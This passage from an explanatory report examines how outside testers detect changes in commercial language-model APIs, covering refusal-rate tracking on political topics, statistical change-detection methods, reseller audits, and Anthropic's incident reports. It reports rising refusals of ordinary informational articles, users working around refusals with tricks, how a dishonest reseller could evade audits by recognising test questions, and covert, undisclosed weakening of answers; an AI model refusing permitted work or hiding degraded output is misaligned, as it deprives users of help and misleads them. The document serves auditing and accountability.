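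Each topic has at most ten articles, so this is a rise from two refusals to six. Even if all four changes went in the same direction, McNemar's test gives a $P$ of 0.125, and some false alarms of this size are likely across 421 topics.

The starting figure is doubtful too, because the round of 18 August covered only 2,650 of the 3,774 entries. Incomplete rounds can be badly misleading. DeepSeek's English refusal rate seemed to jump from 2.5 to 4.7 per cent on 29 August, in a round of only 1,480 entries, after five full rounds with 94 to 98 refusals each. If some of the Israel articles were missing on 18 August, the 20 per cent figure is based on fewer articles than the 60 per cent figure. Both dates come after the change in the handling of long texts, so that change can't have caused the rise directly.

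The second rise was in refusals on abortion. GPT-5 refused none of the abortion articles until the round of 2 September, when it refused two (20 per cent), "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". Its stated reasons included "detailed medical instructions or dosages". A week later, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on abortion reached 30 per cent, or three articles.

Abortion became the category with the highest refusal rate for both models, but a category with few topics can rank highest after only a few refusals. Abortion is one of five categories with a single topic, so two refusals are enough to give it a rate of 20 per cent. The elections category has 25 topics and would need about 50 refusals to reach the same rate. Dai's co-author Danaé Metaxa later reported in an article with Engler that GPT-5's rate returned to its previous level a week after the rise. Either a short-lived change at OpenAI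 or chance could explain the temporary rise.

The Texas legislature was debating a bill against abortion medication in early September and passed it on 3 September. Dai and colleagues mention a possible connection but say they can only speculate. The only evidence for a political cause in either case is timing, which is imprecise because a round takes ten days. Most of the topics also come from a list of issues that pollsters ask Americans about, so there is often a relevant news story around the same time.

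Comparison articles would provide a better test. Because GPT-5 objected to dosages, a tester could add articles that give dosages of unrelated drugs, and articles on abortion politics without medical detail. If refusals rose only for the drug articles, the more likely cause would be a stricter rule on medical instructions; if they rose only for the political articles, it would be the subject of abortion itself.

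### What the hundred reruns show

These are the results of the confirmation run on GPT-4.1, which took place after the rise:

| Article | Refusals in earlier scheduled rounds | Open refusals in 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Regular | 100 |
| Abortion | New | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | None | 75 |
| Skilled worker | None | 0 |

The other 12 responses for "Abortion" were silent non-compliance. The reruns give a good estimate of how often GPT-4.1 refused each article at that time. The 95 per cent interval is 80 to 94 per cent for "Abortion" and 65 to 83 per cent for "Anti-abortion movements". The true rate for "Skilled worker" was probably below 4 per cent.

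The reruns don't show that any of these refusal rates had risen, because nobody had run the articles 100 times before. For example, GPT-4.1 repeated the article "Anti-abortion movements" in the scheduled rounds but refused it three times out of four in the reruns. The refusal rate may have risen sharply, or it may have been high all summer while the single runs happened to produce answers.

The earlier single runs provide a weak baseline. The appendix lists two full GPT-4.1 rounds before the rise. If the refusal rate for "Anti-abortion movements" had been 75 per cent throughout, the chance of no refusal in either round would have been about one in 16 (0.25²). For "Abortion", at 88 per cent, it would have been about one in 70 (0.12²).

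That favours a real increase, but Dai and colleagues picked "Abortion" because its result had just changed. GPT-4.1 refuses about 190 entries per round. If it refused each of them 88 per cent of the time, two or three would still be answered twice and then refused by chance. Dai and colleagues also don't say whether the reruns allowed a second attempt after a length refusal, as the scheduled rounds did. If the reruns didn't, the two sets of results aren't strictly comparable.

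"Skilled worker" is also a limited control. It is so harmless that GPT-4.1 would presumably have repeated it even if the model had become stricter about all sensitive subjects. Testing an article on another contentious subject, with a refusal rate near 50 per cent, would have shown whether the change was specific to abortion.

Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals about abortion probably increased. This is reasonable for GPT-4.1, though less certain than the counts of 88 and 75 suggest. They report no such reruns for GPT-5's abortion articles or for the Israel articles, so the evidence for those two increases comes only from the scheduled runs.

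### Records of real conversations

Logs of real conversations record what people actually ask. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) used such logs mainly to measure whether people stop using a chatbot after a refusal, but the data also contain refusal rates for three pinned versions of GPT-4. The logs come from WildChat, a website that offered free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to publish the conversations. Kireyev selected conversations whose first message got at least a slight risk score from OpenAI's moderation filter, and used the same two judge models to label the replies from all three versions.

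| GPT-4 version | Dates of the log | Conversations | First replies that were refusals | Refusals of the riskiest messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | April–June 2023 | 21,400 | 4.1% | 11% |
| November 2023 | November 2023–March 2024 | 36,410 | 16.3% | 42% |
| January 2024 | January–May 2024 | 24,769 | 9.3% | 26% |

GPT-4 apparently became much stricter during 2023 and then relaxed somewhat. But each version received different messages, so this isn't a repeated test. The messages' median risk score was 0.20 in the first log, 0.18 in the second and 0.12 in the third. Milder messages may explain part of the later fall in refusals, but not the earlier rise. Refusals of the riskiest messages, which are more alike across the logs, also rose and then fell.

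A change in what people ask can look like a change in the model. The refusal rate of OpenAI's November version rose from 8.4 per cent in November 2023 to 25.4 per cent in March 2024. On a monitoring chart, this would look as if OpenAI had made the model much stricter, even though the version was pinned and the temperature stayed at 1.0 in nearly all conversations.

Kireyev attributes the increase to changes in the messages. Adding the date to a statistical model that already used each message's text and risk score hardly improved its predictions of refusals. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. If people wrote about different things in March than in November, the text partly indicates the date, and the statistical model could attribute the effect of a stricter filter to the text.

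Identical messages sent in both months would be better evidence, and the logs contain some repeats. One request, for a story in which a character from the film *Encanto* hypnotises her cousin, appears ten times word for word, and the model refused it nine times. But in the three largest groups of conversations, 85 to 96 per cent of the closely matched pairs come from the same month, so they are of little use for measuring change over time.

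Refusals also affect which messages end up in a log. For the three GPT-4 versions, a refusal lowered the share of people who sent another message by an estimated 17, 13 and 10 percentage points. Across the models in the main analysis, 58 per cent of the messages with text that people sent after a refusal repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20 per cent tried to get around the refusal with a trick.

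Some people also start a new conversation and paste in the same message. In the log of the November version, 93 per cent of conversations came from internet addresses that appear more than once. A few persistent users can therefore raise the refusal rate, and a stricter model may lead people to resend more of the requests it refuses. AI Watchman avoids this problem because its prompts don't depend on earlier answers.

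AI Watchman can't detect changes on subjects outside its list, and it doesn't show how many people a change affects. Logs can help with both, but only for the people whose messages they contain. WildChat attracted many enthusiasts and testers, and Kireyev analysed only English messages. Researchers also have to wait for someone to publish the logs. A tester could combine the methods by sampling real messages from a log and sending them to a service on a schedule, without changing their wording.

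### The case for wider monitoring, and what it costs

Metaxa and Engler want this kind of monitoring to cover far more models, topics, languages and devices. They cite a March 2026 poll in which 46 per cent of Americans said they used AI to get news at least occasionally. They compare the monitoring to the work of education and labour researchers, who have collected data from the same people for decades.

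The August 2026 article mentions one other monitoring project, which ran for four months and found that answers about the 2024 US presidential election changed suddenly a few months before the vote. The article's AI Watchman results still date from August and September 2025. It is more cautious than the original paper about the Israel articles, stating that GPT-4.1's refusal rate "may have" risen substantially.

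AI Watchman doesn't cover the chat apps. To do so, testers would have to run prompts in the apps themselves, from accounts with different histories.

Even the API tests are expensive. Dai and colleagues report that one round uses about 18.8 million input tokens and a similar number of output tokens per dataset. A round costs about $10 for DeepSeek in both languages, $55 for GPT-4.1 and between $150 and $210 for GPT-5. Testing all three models weekly for a year would cost between $11,180 and $14,300, and the fortnightly schedule costs half as much.

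That amount pays for one run per prompt. Metaxa and Engler now recommend 15 to 25, which would raise the cost of weekly testing to between about $168,000 and $358,000 a year for only three models. Even then, the tester could detect only large changes in a single article. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a tester using 15 runs at each date would usually detect a rise in the refusal rate from 10 to about 57 per cent, or from 10 to about 45 per cent with 25 runs.

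With the number of requests it now uses in a round, AI Watchman could run about 250 articles 15 times each, but that is fewer than one article per topic. A compromise would be to keep the single run of every article and add 20 runs each of 50 fixed articles from different subjects. This would take about a quarter more requests and provide the repeated baseline that was missing for abortion, at least for the subjects in the sample.

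Monitoring also takes human labour. Dai and colleagues had to write an almost entirely new list of refusal phrases for GPT-5. They also developed programs to find silent non-compliance, but these required people to check hundreds of responses by hand, so the team left them out of the regular rounds. Adding a language requires someone who knows both the language and the culture.

Metaxa and Engler ask AI companies to make research access cheaper, and they ask foundations and universities for a monitoring system that many researchers can share. They also want legislators to protect auditors from lawsuits, because some social media companies have taken legal action against researchers. Metaxa helps run AI Watchman and would presumably benefit from such funding, but the figures in the original paper support the claim that money is a serious obstacle.

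A provider that offers monitors discounted access could identify their requests and treat them differently. Sharing the results of ordinary paid requests would avoid this and spare several teams from paying for the same prompts. Tests based on token probabilities may detect a change with much less text, but they don't measure whether the model refuses more often.

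## Detecting that an API has changed without knowing how

AI Watchman needs millions of tokens a round because it measures which subjects a model refuses. A tester can use far less text if she only checks whether today's answers come from the same probability distribution as last month's. A *two-sample test* does this without a judge or correct answers, but it can also detect changes that make no difference to users.

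Suppose she asks a model 50 times in March and 50 times in June to name one of three colours:

| | Blue | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 32 | 10 | 8 |
| June | 20 | 12 | 18 |

If nothing has changed, both rows come from one distribution, and the totals (52, 22 and 26) give the best estimate of it. Each row should then contain about 26, 11 and 13. The chi-squared statistic compares the observed counts $O$ with these expected counts $E$:

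$$\chi^2=\sum\frac{(O-E)^2}{E}=2\left(\frac{36}{26}+\frac{1}{11}+\frac{25}{13}\right)\approx 6.8$$

With three colours, chance produces a value this large about 3 times in 100.

She could also write the 100 answers on cards, shuffle them, deal two piles of 50 and calculate the statistic again. If she repeats this a few thousand times, $P$ is the share of deals in which the two piles differ at least as much as the March and June answers did. This *permutation test* works with any measure of difference, so several of the methods below use it.

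### Log probabilities from a single letter

Some APIs return the logarithms of the probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens along with the token the software drew. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the letter "x" as the whole prompt and ask for one token of output. They ignore which token comes back and record the log probabilities. These fluctuate between identical requests, because of the rounding effects described earlier, so the test compares averages. If $\bar a_i$ is the average log probability of token $i$ in a sample and $n$ is the number of different tokens that appear, the statistic is

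$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

A token missing from one response's list gets the lowest value on that list. If three tokens average −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 in the first sample and −0.9, −0.8 and −3.3 in the second, $S$ is (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.3)/3, or about 0.37.

To measure how well this works, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered copies of each of five small open models. They retrained some copies for 1 to 512 steps, deleted some of the weights in others, and added random noise to the rest. They scored each method by its *AUC*, the probability that a changed model gives a higher test statistic than an unchanged one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

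| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities after "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing (described below) | 0.670 | $146 |

The margins of error for the first two methods overlap, so the clearest advantage of log probabilities is that they cost less. All three methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute and changes the weights much less than ordinary fine-tuning does.

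The researchers then queried 189 commercial endpoints of 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They could not know when a provider had changed something, so they chose a strict alarm rule. It compares two adjacent windows of 24 responses and raises an alarm only if $S$ is above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. A value of 1.0 means the probabilities of the listed tokens have changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The rule therefore misses many of the small changes that the method could detect in the laboratory.

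It flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Two of them also appear on the paid versions of free endpoints, so the number of separate events is slightly lower. Thirty-four of the 37 involved open-weight models. A hosting company can round such a model's weights more coarsely or replace the software around them, even though users might expect stability because the weights are public.

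Most of the endpoints belonged to companies that host open models, which partly explains why nearly all the alarms came from them. But the alarm rates also differed. OpenAI and xAI, which serve their own models, had one alarm between them in 9.7 endpoint-years of observation, while the other eight providers had 36 in about 33 endpoint-years.

Nobody has confirmed any of the 37, so the share of false alarms is unknown. When the researchers asked some of the providers about earlier alarms in June and July 2025, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

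The method's main drawback is that only 23 per cent of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities. It can also miss a change that doesn't affect the first token, such as a setting that shortens answers when the service is busy. Providers can obstruct the method too. In September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 for requests made through OpenRouter. This obstruction is minor, since at the prices in the table it would raise the yearly cost from $0.14 to just under $2.

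### Prompts with two nearly tied answers

Where an API returns only text, a tester can look for prompts on which a tiny change in the weights produces a visible change in the answer. Suppose two tokens lead the field and the second scores $g$ points less than the first. By the temperature formula, the second token comes up with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{g/T}}$$

If a small update widens the gap by 0.01, the effect depends on the temperature and on how close the two tokens were to begin with:

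| Gap before and after | Second token at $T=1$ | Second token at $T=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 → 0.01 | 50% → 49.75% | 50% → 0.005% |
| 1 → 1.01 | 26.9% → 26.7% | practically 0% both times |

Detecting either change at the normal temperature takes an enormous sample. At a very low temperature, a handful of requests can show the tied prompt going from two answers to one, but the other prompt's answers still don't show a change.

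In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) use *border inputs*, which are prompts for which a model's most likely next tokens are tied. Exact ties should almost never occur, but limited numerical precision and variation from the server make near-ties behave like ties. To find border inputs, the researchers send an endpoint many one-token prompts at temperature zero, three times each, and keep those that don't always get the same answer. They then run five border inputs 50 times each as a reference. At every later check, they run each one three times and compare the frequencies of the answers with the reference.

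Even if the API has not changed, a prompt with two equally likely answers will give the same answer in all three runs a quarter of the time, so a single prompt cannot reliably signal a change. If the five prompts are independent, all five will do this in about one check in a thousand (0.25⁵).

On altered copies of nine small models, the method reached an AUC of 0.90, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best other method that used only text had an AUC of 0.61 at a similar cost, and reaching 0.88 with it cost $67 a year. Even when the change was a single step of fine-tuning, the first method's AUC was 0.87.

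The researchers found at least one border input for between 73 and 78 per cent of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how hard they searched. They searched only cheap endpoints, so the figure may not apply to the most expensive models. The method failed on two endpoints because they hide the model's reasoning, including the first token. It is also of little use where a provider doesn't let customers lower the temperature, as with GPT-6 Astra. After an alarm, the tester may have to look for new border inputs, since the old ones may no longer produce ties.

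The researchers also monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Outside evidence confirms one of these changes, but none of the 37 log-probability alarms. Together AI, a hosting company, recorded in its changelog that on 29 January it redirected the name Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Two other alarms concerned a DeepSeek model that Together had redirected six days earlier, but they came from other hosts, which may have made the same swap.

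### Larger samples of ordinary text

The methods so far look at one token. Longer answers can reveal changes in length, style and tone, but the tester has to collect more of them. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, had models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, and measured features of each text, such as the number of words and how positive it sounds. They compared the features with the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test*. For word counts, let $F_1(x)$ be the share of March texts with at most $x$ words and $F_2(x)$ the same share for June. The statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

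$$D=\max_x\left|F_1(x)-F_2(x)\right|$$

If 40 per cent of the March texts and 55 per cent of the June texts have at most 100 words, $D$ is at least 0.15. With 200 texts from each date, a $D$ of about 0.14 or more is significant at the 5 per cent level.

A complete change of model is easy to detect this way, but it is much harder to detect a partial change, in which the provider sends a few per cent of requests to a new model. Dima and colleagues mixed texts from two OpenAI models and compared sets whose proportions differed by a fixed amount. With 11,000 texts in each set, word count detected a difference of 3 percentage points in 97 per cent of comparisons and a difference of 2 points in none. With 22,000 texts in each set, it detected a difference of 2 points in 84 per cent of comparisons, but never detected a difference of 1 point.

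If 1 per cent of the texts come from another model, the underlying curves can differ by at most 0.01, but the formula gives a detection threshold of about 0.013 for 22,000 texts a side. The $P$ values for the 1 per cent mixtures, 1.000 and 0.995, suggest that the paired sets shared most of their texts. Two separately collected sets would differ more by chance, so the detection rates would be less clear-cut in practice.

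To check for false alarms, the researchers split each of five models' texts in half and compared the halves, and found no significant differences. They give no price for monitoring, but 22,000 texts from the wordier of the two models came to 6.2 million tokens. At $12 per million output tokens, the price assumed in the log-probability study, each round would cost about $75.

The test can also detect a changed system prompt that nobody would notice from single answers. In another experiment, Llama 3 wrote 3,000 book reviews with its normal system prompt and 3,000 more after researchers added a line calling it the darkest and saddest model ever and an instruction to ignore that line. The average sentiment score fell from 0.58 to 0.42, a drop very unlikely to be due to chance. A line calling it the brightest and happiest model also lowered the score, to 0.48. The test would miss a change that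 affects none of the chosen features, such as different facts in reviews of the same length and tone.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that uses shorter answers and checks more often. It sends 800 requests for a few tokens each and converts the responses into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their content. It then uses a permutation test to compare this "fingerprint" with an earlier one.

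A test at the 5 per cent level would raise about 36 false alarms a month if it ran every hour. Stability Monitor therefore adds up the evidence over successive fingerprints and raises an alarm only when the total passes a threshold. In trials on a local server, it detected a new model, a new version, different serving software and coarser rounding of the weights at the first fingerprint after the change. It took 18 fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

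### Comparison with a trusted copy

A tester with no earlier answers from an API can still check whether it serves the model it advertises, if she can run that model somewhere she trusts. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) introduced a two-sample test for this in *Model Equality Testing*, and it can also compare one API's outputs from two dates.

They took 25 fragments of Wikipedia text in five languages and had each model continue them at temperature 1, with about ten continuations per fragment. To compare two continuations of a fragment, they count the positions at which both have the same token. The test statistic is, up to a scaling factor,

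$$\text{(agreement within set 1)}+\text{(agreement within set 2)}-2\times\text{(agreement between sets)}$$

If two continuations from the same set agree at 20 positions on average, and two from different sets agree at only 14, the result is 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12. If both sets come from the same distribution, the result should be close to zero.

In simulations with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the test's median power was 77.4 per cent against watermarks (hidden statistical marks in the text) and several degrees of *quantisation* (storing the weights with fewer digits to save money). It was much weaker against the mildest quantisation, 16-bit rounding. It detected every swap between unrelated models, but only about three-quarters of swaps within the Llama family. The later comparison had a low AUC of 0.670 because it involved far smaller changes, so it is consistent with these results.

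Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints that served four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, using Meta's published weights as the reference. They flagged 11. An endpoint passed if it matched either the full-precision weights or the 16-bit version, so ordinary rounding could not fail it. Each audit cost less than a dollar. (Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says that Together did not see the results before publication.)

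A flagged endpoint may still be serving the same model. The outputs of Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were, yet its continuations looked like Llama's with less variety. A lower temperature than the tester requested could cause this. On programming problems, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in the gap between their accuracies.

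Resellers, which pass requests on to other companies' models, can profit from fraud by charging for an expensive model and serving a cheap one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Model Equality Testing to three unofficial resellers. At one of them, the answers sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the official ones on both mathematics and science questions. According to the study, passing the test doesn't prove a reseller is honest, since the test only covers the sampled answers.

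A cheaper test works much like the colour example. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses five questions that ask a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models have stable preferences in such choices. The auditor asks the reseller each question 50 times, compares the counts with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted source, and combines the five chi-squared tests into one $P$ value. An audit costs $0.003 to $0.048, and the stored answers have a one-time cost of $0.06 to $0.96.

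The researchers tested the audit on all 240 ways of selling one of 16 models as another. For the four models they examined most closely, it was right more than 99.5 per cent of the time on average. These averages are a poor measure of false alarms, because each covers 16 cases, and the reseller is honest in only one. If the audit wrongly accused the honest reseller 8 per cent of the time, the average would fall by only half a percentage point. The test is designed for a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

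False accusations become much more common if the reseller serves the right model with different settings. Miao and colleagues tested 26 such changes, including extra system prompts and different temperatures. With small changes, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69 per cent of the audits. DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1 per cent after moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer in lower case. A customer who wants exactly what she requested may welcome knowing about these changes, but a failed audit doesn't prove that the reseller swapped the model. A dishonest reseller could also pass by recognising the five questions and sending them to the genuine model.

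### Harmless changes and unnoticed filters

All these methods react to a difference in output, whatever its cause or importance. In December 2025 Stability Monitor raised an alarm for an open model hosted by Parasail. Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that the company had moved to another hardware provider. The model was presumably the same, and the alarm is not evidence that users got worse answers. One of the 37 log-probability alarms, at the host Chutes, came from tokens that changed while their probabilities stayed the same. The researchers suspect a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text.

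Some services trigger an alarm on almost every test. In November 2025, nearly every fingerprint of the model Kimi K2 at the host DeepInfra did so, while the endpoint of the model's developer, Moonshot, triggered none. If a provider spreads requests over different machines, such alarms may reflect constant variation rather than a series of updates, and a tester learns little from each additional alarm.

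The opposite error, missing a real change, matters more for research on refusals. Fine-tuning usually changes all the weights, so it can affect responses to unrelated prompts. Gao and colleagues detected that a model had been trained on computer code from its continuations of Wikipedia articles. A separate filter that blocks questions about abortion would not affect the responses to the letter "x" or a request to choose a colour, so the monitor would miss it however many questions it blocked.

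Something like this may have happened in summer 2025, when Dai and colleagues recorded the rises in GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel and abortion. Chauvin and colleagues were sending "x" to GPT-4.1 at the time, and none of OpenAI's endpoints triggered an alarm. A large retraining would probably have triggered one. The lack of an alarm is compatible with a filter on particular subjects, an update too small for the strict alarm rule, or chance fluctuations in the refusal counts.

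### From an alarm to a fuller test

Chauvin and colleagues propose log-probability tracking as a cheap first step that triggers a more thorough investigation. For refusals, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Before anything happens, she runs her full set of prompts, with at least 20 runs each for a sample of them, and stores the answers.
2. She sends the one-letter query every hour.
3. After an alarm, she checks that the new values persist for a day or two, which rules out a brief disturbance.
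4. She repeats the full set with the same settings and judge, and compares the refusals prompt by prompt.
5. If the refusals haven't changed, she records the date and carries on. In either case the new answers become the baseline for the next alarm.

At $55 a round, running AI Watchman's prompts on GPT-4.1 every week costs $2,860 a year. At the average rate of 0.86 alarms per endpoint per year, running them after each alarm would cost about $47 a year. Catching filters that the one-letter query can't detect still requires some scheduled rounds, and one a month would add $660 a year.

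An hourly monitor can also show when a model changed. If the change comes in the middle of one of AI Watchman's ten-day rounds, that round's refusal rate mixes answers from before and after it. Knowing when the change happened lets the tester separate them, as long as she has stored the time of each answer.

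## What developers' incident reports say had changed

Outside testers who suspect that a model has changed rarely learn whether they were right. Outside evidence confirms only one of the changes that Chauvin and colleagues suspected in their two monitoring studies. But developers sometimes investigate complaints about their own services and publish the cause. These reports are the closest thing to an answer key for repeated testing, because readers can work out which tests would have detected a change that the developer admits.

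### Three faults in one month

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had got worse. Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these complaints from the usual feedback, and began investigating only in late August. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), which Anthropic published on 17 September, describes three separate faults in the systems that run the models.

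The first was misrouting. From 5 August the router sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming feature allowing prompts of up to a million tokens. These servers gave worse answers to ordinary short prompts. At first this affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers raised the share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August.

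The second fault, which began on 25 August, was a wrong setting on some servers that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and generated code might contain an obvious syntax error.

The third problem emerged when Anthropic repaired another one. Before the software picks a word, it narrows the candidates to the most likely ones, and on some of Anthropic's hardware several chips share this job. Some steps ran at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit, so they could rank words differently and drop the most likely one. Anthropic had patched this in December 2024. In late August 2025 it rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the patch, which no longer seemed necessary. But the patch had also been masking a fault in a shortcut for finding the most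 likely words. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, the shortcut returned completely wrong results, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic confirmed the third fault on Claude Haiku 3.5. It removed the new code from Opus 3 after users reported matching problems. Its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but they removed the code there as a precaution. So even with full access to the system, Anthropic couldn't establish whether Sonnet 4 had the problem.

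The faults affected some services much more than others. On Amazon's cloud, misrouting peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests, about a ninetieth of the peak on Anthropic's own service. On Google's cloud it stayed below 0.0004 per cent, and the other two faults didn't affect third-party clouds. Two testers using the same prompts and model through different services could therefore have reached opposite conclusions that were each correct for the service tested.

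### Reaching a faulty server and noticing it

If a share $q$ of requests goes to the wrong server and a user sends $n$ independent requests, the probability that at least one of them ends up there is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

At the early rate of 0.8 per cent, the probability that at least one of 100 requests is affected is $1-0.992^{100}\approx 0.55$. At the peak rate of 16 per cent, the probability for ten requests is $1-0.84^{10}\approx 0.83$.

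But the requests weren't independent. The routing was "sticky", so a wrong server that had answered one message would probably answer the follow-ups too. If it always did, someone who sent 100 messages in ten conversations of ten would have only ten chances of reaching a wrong server. At 0.8 per cent each, the probability of reaching at least one would fall from 55 to 8 per cent. Sticky routing therefore gives a few people a whole series of bad answers and most people none, which fits the contradictory reports that Anthropic received. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message misrouted.

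A tester who opens a new conversation for every prompt avoids this problem and can properly estimate the share of misrouted requests, but she will not see what a user sees when their requests keep going to the wrong server.

A user whose request reaches a wrong server may also well not notice. Anthropic doesn't say how much worse the answers were, but if, for example, a correct server failed 10 per cent of the time on some programming task and a wrong one 30 per cent, only one misrouted request in five would fail because of the misrouting. At the early rate, 100 requests would have a 55 per cent chance of including a misrouted one, but only a 15 per cent chance of including a failure caused by misrouting. For ten requests at the peak, the chances would be 83 and 28 per cent. A user who sent 100 requests would also see about ten ordinary failures, and couldn't tell them from one caused by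 misrouting.

The change would also be hard to detect from the average failure rate. With these invented failure rates, the overall rate would rise from 10 to 10.16 per cent in early August and to 13.2 per cent in the worst hour. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a tester would need about 555,000 runs at each date to detect the first rise. Detecting the second would take about 1,570 runs at each date, and the later set would all have to fall within that hour.

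Even one Thai greeting in an English answer about tax law is strong evidence of a fault, because a correctly working model almost never puts Thai characters in such an answer. A short script can search every stored answer for Thai characters, and Anthropic has since added a check of this kind to its release process.

Anthropic's existing checks had missed all three faults. The company says it relied too much on noisy evaluations, which didn't detect the problems users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change to the servers. Anthropic promised to run evaluations continuously on the live service.

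### Claude Code in spring 2026

Half a year later, users complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, again lists three causes, this time in the software around the model. Anthropic says its API was unaffected, which implies that the weights hadn't changed.

1. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium, because the models sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen.
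2. On 26 March it released a change to save cost and time when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once. Through a bug, it deleted it again at every later turn, so the model carried on with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices.
3. On 16 April it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task required more.

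Anthropic reversed each change separately:

| Dates in 2026 | Lower effort | Discarded reasoning | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Yes | No | No |
| 26 March–6 April | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7–9 April | No | Yes | No |
| 10–15 April | No | No | No |
| 16–19 April | No | No | Yes |

To a user, this could easily look like one long decline. The first problem didn't affect people who had changed the effort setting by hand, and the second didn't affect those who never left a session idle. People who took long breaks had trouble until 10 April, or presumably later if they didn't update the program. Averaging over all sessions would have mixed these groups and shown an uneven deterioration with no clear starting date.

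Anthropic introduced the length limit on the day it released Opus 4.7, so a user who compared the new model in Claude Code with her memories of Opus 4.6 was also comparing two system prompts.

Anthropic gives a different reason why its checks didn't stop each change. Its tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results, but it accepted this in return for speed. A message in the program explained the change, but most people kept the new default. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments, one of which suppressed the bug in most sessions, then made it hard to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week.

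Anthropic had tested the length limit for several weeks and found no loss on the evaluations it chose. During the investigation, it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

A drop of this size is easy to miss. If a model solves 70 per cent of the tasks without the instruction and 67 per cent with it, detecting the difference by comparing two separate samples takes about 3,760 runs in each. A drop this small can also appear by chance when a company runs many evaluations, and the report does not give the number of evaluations or the size of the one that showed the drop. Chance is a less likely explanation because two models had similar results.

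### What Anthropic hid in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic made the next change deliberately. On 9 June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 with new filters for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). When a filter triggered in the chat app, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead and the app told the user.

Anthropic treated requests to help build the most advanced language models differently. Its *System Card* (2026) no longer contains the original description of these safeguards, but Willison (2026) quotes it in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The safeguards would "not be visible to the user", and Fable 5 would "not fall back to a different model" but would answer the request itself, less well. Anthropic said this could be done by, for example, changing the prompt, pushing the model's internal calculations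 in a chosen direction while it runs ("steering vectors"), or adding a small set of specially trained weights, but it didn't say which method it used.

Press accounts disagree about how the first version worked. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, writes that the program would default to a less capable model, and Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* describes quiet rerouting. But Anthropic openly announced the rerouting to Opus 4.8 for the other subjects, and extended it to language-model development only later, to replace the first version. The revised system card supports Willison's quotation, since it says the first version involved "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, also correctly reports that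 a user could receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing that anything was missing.

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, so a random sample of 1,000 requests would have had a 26 per cent chance of including at least one affected request. But the company expected the affected traffic to come from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, about 30 per cent of their requests would have got a weakened answer. They probably send more than average, which would lower the share, but the problem would still have been serious for them.

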